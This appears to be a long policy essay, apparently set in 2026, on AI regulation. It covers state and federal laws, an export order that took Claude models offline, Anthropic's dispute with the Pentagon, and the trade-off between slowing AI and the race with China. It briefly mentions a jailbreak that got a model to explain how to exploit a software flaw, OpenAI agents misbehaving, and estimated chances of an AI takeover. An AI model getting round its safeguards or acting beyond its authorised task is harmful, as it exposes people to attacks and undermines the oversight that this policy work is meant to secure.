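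The value of that bargain depends largely on how easily officials could strengthen the federal rules later. States have acted faster than Congress. If a federal law blocked them, only Congress could respond to a new danger, unless it had authorized an agency to update the rules. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both, but would accept federal rules that override the states on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

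Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI will be a top priority. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. For at least the next year, the state laws and the EU's Act are likely to remain the main binding rules on frontier labs.

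### Capture or conviction?

Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it can follow more easily than its competitors can. He calls the result "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicts that it would create long queues for model approval while China carried on without such constraints.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. The state laws partly support him, because they apply in full only once a company's revenue reaches $500 million. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. His example shows that regulation doesn't always destroy competition, but it is weaker evidence about rules that require approval for each new product, because restaurants don't need official approval for each new dish.

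Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to companies just above the threshold. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, it would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue but about 0.8% of the revenue of a company that earned $600 million. A cautious regulator would also be stricter with open models, because it can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This strictness would help Anthropic and OpenAI against rivals such as Meta. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but he has not explained how officials could reverse the release of one.

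Companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Nvidia sells more chips when labs train more models, so its financial interest in this debate is at least as clear as Anthropic's.

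The best evidence of whether a company sincerely supports regulation is who would bear the burden of the rules it backs. A sincere company should accept rules that burden it heavily and let officials use the powers those rules give them against it. It should also support a stronger bill when one has a chance of passing, and follow its own proposal before the law requires it to.

Anthropic's record on these points is mixed. It helped pass three state laws that bind it, and it has delayed its next training run. In October, however, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, outside evaluators would have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking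 a model, and the court would have been required to weigh the harm of blocking it but not the harm of leaving it on the market. The bill would also have overridden the three state laws that Anthropic had supported.

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security, automated research and models that escape containment. He thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the government had recently targeted it. That explanation is plausible and somewhat sympathetic, but the draft would still have made it harder for anyone to stop a dangerous Claude model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's June proposals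 into legal language and said it left out some things the company wanted.

Amodei's November principles are much stronger than the October draft, especially on state laws and internal training. The bill Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of its motives than either document. If that bill lets an agency halt a training run immediately and hear the company's appeal afterwards, Anthropic will be accepting a business risk that a company interested only in regulatory capture would try to avoid.

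## Government pressure without new legislation

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to take two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although Congress has not passed a law that lets an official halt a dangerous model.

Governments can use their existing powers to put pressure on labs. They are large customers, they can tell their contractors which suppliers to avoid, and they decide what companies may export. They also hold classified information that a lab may need, such as the results of secret tests. Sometimes an official can influence a company just by reminding it of these powers, which leaves no order for a court to review.

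### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies test models' hacking abilities in secret and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can help choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

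The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government still gains some power from keeping the tests classified, because a lab can't tell whether its model is covered without asking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined "covered" narrowly. The order also focuses on hacking ability, so it would do little to enforce a promise to keep a model within its authorised task.

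### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend against hackers. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

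Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later reported that eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration.

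Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious reason to play down the problem. But other researchers could check its claim because they can use the same models. The government, however, published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to.

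The pressure produced quick results, whereas California's attorney general would have had to win a lawsuit just to collect a fine. On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

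### A weak legal claim can still work

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two powers. One lets it place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used either power to justify a worldwide rule covering every foreigner.

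A user in Canada who types a question to Claude doesn't receive a copy of the model, which stays on a server. The Commerce Department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The government's best argument is that a model's answers can themselves contain controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controls on some answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

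A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its choice is understandable, because its newest models might have stayed offline for months while a court decided. A government with a weak legal position can therefore still get much of what it wants from a lab if waiting for a ruling would harm the lab too much.

### Voluntary in name?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it limited the model to about 20 companies that officials had approved. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected anything so strict. OpenAI said the process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release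 on 8 July.

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He makes the full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that, in practice, the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. Labs have also seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement to a limited release is therefore weak evidence of whether it felt free to refuse.

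Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

The government denies this. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order rules out compulsory licensing and that the White House said on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He came very close to admitting that a lab that refuses risks having its models restricted.

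Conner seems right about the effect. But a normal licensing system would treat labs better, because it would have a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists them.

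There is a fair case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and labs could train their models to score just below the threshold. It is much harder to justify hiding who makes the decision or how long it may take. Conner also asks whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

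Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a model while a company the president's family had invested in released its own. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But a lab that suspected favouritism would have no published rule to compare its treatment with.

The government's control over releases also didn't cover OpenAI's internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of the administration clearing GPT-5.6 for public release.

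Emergencies sometimes require officials to act before they can explain themselves. Conner accepts this and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies. One such remedy in June might have been to give Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique while Fable stayed online.

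### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when it received the June letter. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

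On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. The designation also bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Congress wrote the powers behind this designation to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems, and officials normally apply them to companies from countries the United States considers adversaries.

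The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to fight them in different courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement security |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Judge suspended the designation on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend it in April |
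| Main ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the government, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The California judge found that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The second case remained separate (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government told the appeals court that the California decision did not help Anthropic there because it concerned a different action under a different statute (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

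The appeals court agreed with the government that Claude could be a security risk, partly because Anthropic can influence how its models behave. A military that relies on Claude has some reason to worry about this, since an officer may not know what the model will do during an operation that Anthropic thinks breaks its terms. In April the same court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as MeriTalk reports.

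Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if it disliked the terms, and that the law required Hegseth to try less drastic measures first (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

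Both sides have a point, but the government's security argument would be more convincing if the government had made it before the dispute over terms. Hegseth had been willing to keep using Claude if Anthropic gave up its two limits, even though Anthropic could have influenced the model just as easily after giving them up. He also celebrated the June export controls, writing of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

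The second designation remained in force on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When a company and an elected government disagree

A democratic argument for Hegseth's demand is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, the country's defence policy would depend partly on the consciences of a few executives, some of whom would have worse judgement than Anthropic's executives.

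But "any lawful use" is a low standard for a new technology, since a use can be lawful merely because Congress has not considered it yet. The government's claim would be stronger if Congress had debated both uses and voted to allow them. Anthropic was also only refusing to supply autonomous weapons itself, not trying to stop the Pentagon from buying them from somebody else.

It would be sensible to let companies decide what they sell and the government decide what it buys. A company that refuses the government's terms on principle would then lose the contract. If officials also punish it for refusing, they make other companies afraid to act on their principles. The Pentagon could still exclude a supplier that was likely to sabotage its systems, but it should have to show more than a disagreement about terms.

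This division works less well if all the labs refuse together. If one lab refuses, the government can go to a rival, as the Pentagon did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI. If every frontier lab held to the same limit, their executives could in effect veto a lawful policy, and the case for overriding them would be much stronger. OpenAI says its agreement kept both of Anthropic's limits. If so, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

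In June the government forced Anthropic to be more cautious than the company thought necessary, while in the Pentagon dispute it punished Anthropic for being too cautious. Developers who want officials to push labs towards safety therefore have reason to worry about powers that depend so heavily on who holds office. If a lab made the promise about authorised tasks, one official might withhold an export licence from a rival that hadn't, while another, impatient for a better military model, might call the lab an unreliable supplier.

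## What each route costs in technological progress

When the Commerce Department forced two Claude models offline in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks, but the order did not forbid the company from training its next model. People use "slowing AI down" to mean at least four different things, and each burdens different people.

### Four kinds of slowing

The most drastic route is to stop training models more capable than those that already exist, though people could still use the existing ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that the US government could enforce a temporary stop by making labs use all their computing power to serve customers.

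Slowing capability growth is a milder option. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power a lab uses to make its models more capable. In their example, a lab cuts this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid self-improvement by a year.

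A lab can also delay a release while its research carries on. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 and used it internally from February, but because of the model's hacking abilities it held back a preview until April and then gave access only to selected organisations. Such a delay protects outsiders from people who would misuse the model, but it doesn't prevent accidents during internal tests, and it gives the lab a private head start. Losing access to a model harms customers more if they already depend on it. After the June order, the British government began to assess what losing access to American models would do to its economy and security, Kahn writes, citing the Financial Times.

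The fourth kind only adds cost. A lab pays for audits, paperwork and monitoring but otherwise works as before. The extra cost slows the lab down if it can't buy enough chips or hire enough people to compensate.

The promise about authorised tasks would pause development of one model until the lab had the evidence, so the progress lost depends on how long that takes. If a new model normally took six months and the evidence added six weeks, the lab would progress at about 80% of its former speed.

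### What a delay might cost

Most people who want a halt want it to bind every country. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, calls for an international pause backed by a treaty, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Supporters of a halt think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so building it a year later helps only if somebody solves that problem in the meantime. Larsen and Dean, who propose pacing, partly agree. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. It is hard to decide when a halt should end. A halt that lasts until someone proves superintelligence is safe could go on for decades, because no one knows what such a proof would look like.

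Amodei supports slowing AI development now without halting it, but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares aligning those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The weakness of early models is a good reason to save most of the delay for later. But he is a little too dismissive of a pause in 2023, since companies could have used the extra time for work that doesn't need capable models, such as protecting their weights from theft.

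He also takes seriously the harm that delay can do to people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The investor Marc Andreessen has a similar hope but reaches the opposite conclusion, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths.

A rough calculation shows where the two men differ. About 60 million people die each year. If a slowdown caused a one-year delay in medical advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die. There are about eight billion people, so the slowdown would still, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a very low bar for someone who puts the risk from a rushed superintelligence at 10%, but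 someone who thinks the risk is practically zero will see only the six million deaths.

The figure of six million is probably too high for a modest slowdown. Clinical trials take years however quickly an AI finds a drug, and scientists are far from exhausting what today's models can do. But the reduction in risk is even harder to estimate, and nobody can measure it to a fraction of a percentage point.

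### The objection about China

Many opponents of slowing AI development worry less about lost benefits than about who would get ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen calling Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and argues that the idea of a race benefits the companies promoting it. Their interest is a reason to check the idea, though it could still be true.

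Thiessen's Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) gives the most worrying version of this argument. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building them faster. But better AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind now might never catch up. Thiessen takes the argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI weapons and would benefit from an arms race.

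Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the race has a finish line and points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But four years could be a long time if the leader's AI were improving itself.

Amodei accepts much of the worry. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

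### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival would need L months at full speed to reach the leader's present position. The leader then drops to a fraction r of its former speed, while the rival carries on at full speed. In each month the rival makes one month's worth of progress and the leader makes r, so the gap shrinks by 1 − r. The rival catches up after

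L/(1 − r) months.

If the leader is nine months ahead and drops to half speed, the rival catches up after 9/0.5 = 18 months. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative.

| Leader's new speed | Rival catches up after, from a 3-month lead | From a 9-month lead | From a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Half | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
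| 80% | 15 months | 45 months | 60 months |

A lab that started nine months ahead and lost six weeks per model by keeping the promise about authorised tasks would therefore stay ahead for almost four years.

Whatever speed the leader slows to, it can lose only L months of progress before the rival draws level. Working at half speed for 18 months puts the leader nine months behind where it would have been, and so does working at 80% speed for 45 months. A gentler slowdown spreads the loss over a longer period, which gives people more time to notice that a rival is gaining and to change course.

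### How large the American lead is

Estimates from 2026 put American AI labs about two to nine months ahead of Chinese labs. Asia Society estimates a gap of two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November article from Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives six to nine. The lead may be growing. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes it as widening from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also warns of a gap of up to nine months. Both connect this to American efforts to cut off Chinese labs' access to chips and the outputs of American models.

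China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result. Even if its figure is accurate, it may be a poor guide to how long the gap would take to close, since a 3% improvement might take a week on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In August 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model had slightly beaten Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. But it was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks, which is arguably more dangerous, with 54.4% against 78.0%. Release dates can also be misleading. Noahpinion points out that GLM-5.3 came out four months after the preview of Mythos, but Anthropic had finished training the original Mythos three months before the preview. The true gap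 was therefore longer than four months, unless Z.ai held its own model back for just as long.

China's shortage of computing power is clearer. Freedom Frequency estimates that America has roughly seven times as much, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Research at Epoch AI also finds a large gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, matches about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the central estimate, which is far above even the top of that range. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth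 as much computing power as Nvidia and doubt that it will catch up by 2030. The national gap is smaller because Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips.

### What the sum ignores

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader, but Chinese labs learn a lot from American ones. They use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they train their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If America slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely, although the lead is only four to eight months.

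Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. When the leader runs at speed r, the rival runs at 0.5 + 0.5r. The gap then shrinks by 0.5(1 − r) a month, so all the times in the table double.

Parrack warns that a rival could also close most or all of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights. A lab that slowed its research for six months to improve its security might end up further ahead than one that raced and then had its best model stolen.

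Parrack thinks computing power is America's real advantage. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. When the two labs' models are equally capable, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so he estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, it could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. One objection he considers is that China might pool its chips in one project. If that project had one unit of computing power and four American labs split nine units equally, each American lab would have 2.25 units and, by the square-root rule, would still work 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project.

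This makes the simple formula look too pessimistic, since a leader with that much spare capacity could slow down considerably and still move at least as fast as its rival. But Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It also assumes that extra chips speed up research about as much as he thinks, which is hard to test from outside the labs.

The formula also compares pacing with a sprint in which nothing goes wrong. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. He suggests that steadier work might be just as fast. That is possible, but OpenAI had an unusually bad year, and a careful lab would have setbacks too.

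However, the formula assumes constant speeds. If AI research accelerates itself, a leader who lets a rival catch up may not be able to pull ahead again by returning to full speed. This is the best reason to keep part of the lead in reserve. The same acceleration is also a reason to fear losing control of the AI, because it would leave less time to correct a mistake.

Finally, China might slow down too. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone there was changing their mind in a similar way. China does regulate AI, and Kahn points out that some of its rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than America's. Sacks may still be right that China would not adopt the same constraints as America. Noahpinion argues that China would be more willing to cooperate if America were comfortably ahead, which suggests negotiating before giving up the lead.

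### What regulation has done to innovation elsewhere

Economists have measured how some rules affect invention, though none of them studied frontier AI. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines the many French labour laws that apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Firms just under the threshold, which would face new burdens if they grew, were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products rose. Using a model fitted to these data, the paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements, with little effect on radical inventions.

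The dip below the threshold is good evidence that firms respond to such rules. The 5.4% figure is less certain because it depends on the model. Neither result applies easily to AI. California's full duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a company near that line would be very unlikely to give up growth to avoid publishing a safety framework. But a company might keep its training runs just under 10^26 operations, and a law with expensive duties and a low threshold could discourage small developers, as the French rules do.

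Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) reported a more alarming result in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never made would probably have been popular. The economists estimated that in the long run the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

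That study is a serious warning for anyone drafting rules for the thousands of small companies that build products on AI models, but it is much less relevant to frontier labs. A hobbyist may abandon an app to avoid a day of legal work, whereas Anthropic could pay for an audit with a few hours' revenue. Neither study weighs these losses against what the rules were meant to protect, such as workers' rights and privacy.

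Regulation can also encourage invention. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, which sometimes save more than the rules cost. This is now called the Porter hypothesis. There is fairly good evidence that such rules encourage innovation, but much less that firms usually end up richer. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries facing higher pollution-control costs later spent more on research, though they did not clearly obtain more patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared firms covered by the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it, and found that the market increased low-carbon patents by as much as 10% without reducing other patents.

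For AI, this suggests that a rule requiring evidence of good behaviour would lead to more research on how to obtain it. If a law made every lab keep the promise about authorised tasks, the first lab to invent a convincing test would get months ahead of its rivals. Customers also want agents that stay within their tasks, so labs might recover part of the cost through sales. A cap on capabilities has no such built-in benefit, because a lab couldn't escape the cap by inventing something.

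### The scientists who paused their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

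About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the risk. A fairly safe experiment needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while a dangerous one needed a sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. They advised against a few experiments altogether. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of America's biological research, turned these ideas into guidelines and required its grant recipients to follow them.

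Experiments designed to test the dangers found less danger than people had feared, and the institutes relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979. By the early 1980s most experiments faced few restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the original letter, came to regret the moratorium.

The guidelines seem to have done little lasting damage to the field. Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, opened two months before they appeared. In 1978 its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria using genes they had built chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently than genes from human tissue. A rival team from Harvard had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed because of contamination. American regulators approved Genentech's insulin in 1982. The rules delayed the Harvard team, but they may also have steered Genentech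 towards a method that worked.

Biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. Their voluntary pause lasted only about seven months. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on the same public funders, so a scientist who broke the rules risked losing a grant. No company was yet selling products made this way, so delaying an experiment would not lower anyone's share price. The researchers could also identify the dangerous experiments in advance and test on a small scale whether their fears were justified. In AI, the danger grows with the same abilities that customers pay for, and the evidence since 2023 has made many developers more worried.

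Rivalry between states was already a problem at the time of Asilomar. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering, and openness among scientists did not reveal it. A secret AI project would at least need a lot of chips and electricity, which are easier to detect than a few flasks.

### The likely delay from each route

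The routes differ greatly in how much progress they put at risk. The delays below are rough judgements based on what happened in 2026 and the estimates above.

| Route | Main kind of slowing | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Professional codes and oaths | Added cost | Almost none; perhaps days per training run if a licensed engineer had to approve it |
| Petitions, refusals and resignations | Delayed release | Usually none, occasionally weeks |
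| A company's own safety rules | Delayed release, with short stops in training | Weeks per model |
| Joint pledges without a limit | Added cost | Almost none |
| State laws on transparency | Added cost | Almost none |
| Informal government pressure | Delayed release | About two or three weeks for each model affected in 2026 |
| A regulator able to block models | Delayed release or a stop in training | Weeks to months per model |
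| A limit on all American labs | Slower growth of capabilities | About a year in total before China catches up |
| An agreement that includes China | Slower growth or a full stop | Years, possibly decades |

Monitoring can slow research only slightly. If it adds 20% to the computing power needed, the same chips do about 83% as much work. By Parrack's square-root rule, research then runs at about 91% of its former speed, a loss of roughly one month of progress a year. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the safety measures then under discussion would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 to 2%.

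Release delays also seem to have slowed progress little so far. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and released a better model in November. A regulator could slow progress more if it had too few testers, as Sacks fears, because even safe models would have to wait in a queue. A legal deadline for each decision would limit that delay, provided that the regulator could still reject a model.

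The routes in the last two rows of the table sacrifice much more technological progress. The AI Futures Project gives an invented example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and careful regulation reduces this to 40% while America stays ahead of China. If the real risks were close to these, a year's delay would be well worthwhile, but 40% would still be a terrible risk, which is why the group prefers an international agreement. If the risk is tiny, decades of delay would be one of the most harmful mistakes governments ever made.

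During a long agreement, countries would also keep accumulating chips that they were not allowed to use for training. The AI Futures Project warns that if the agreement then collapsed, they could turn all of those chips to AI research at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had slowed down.
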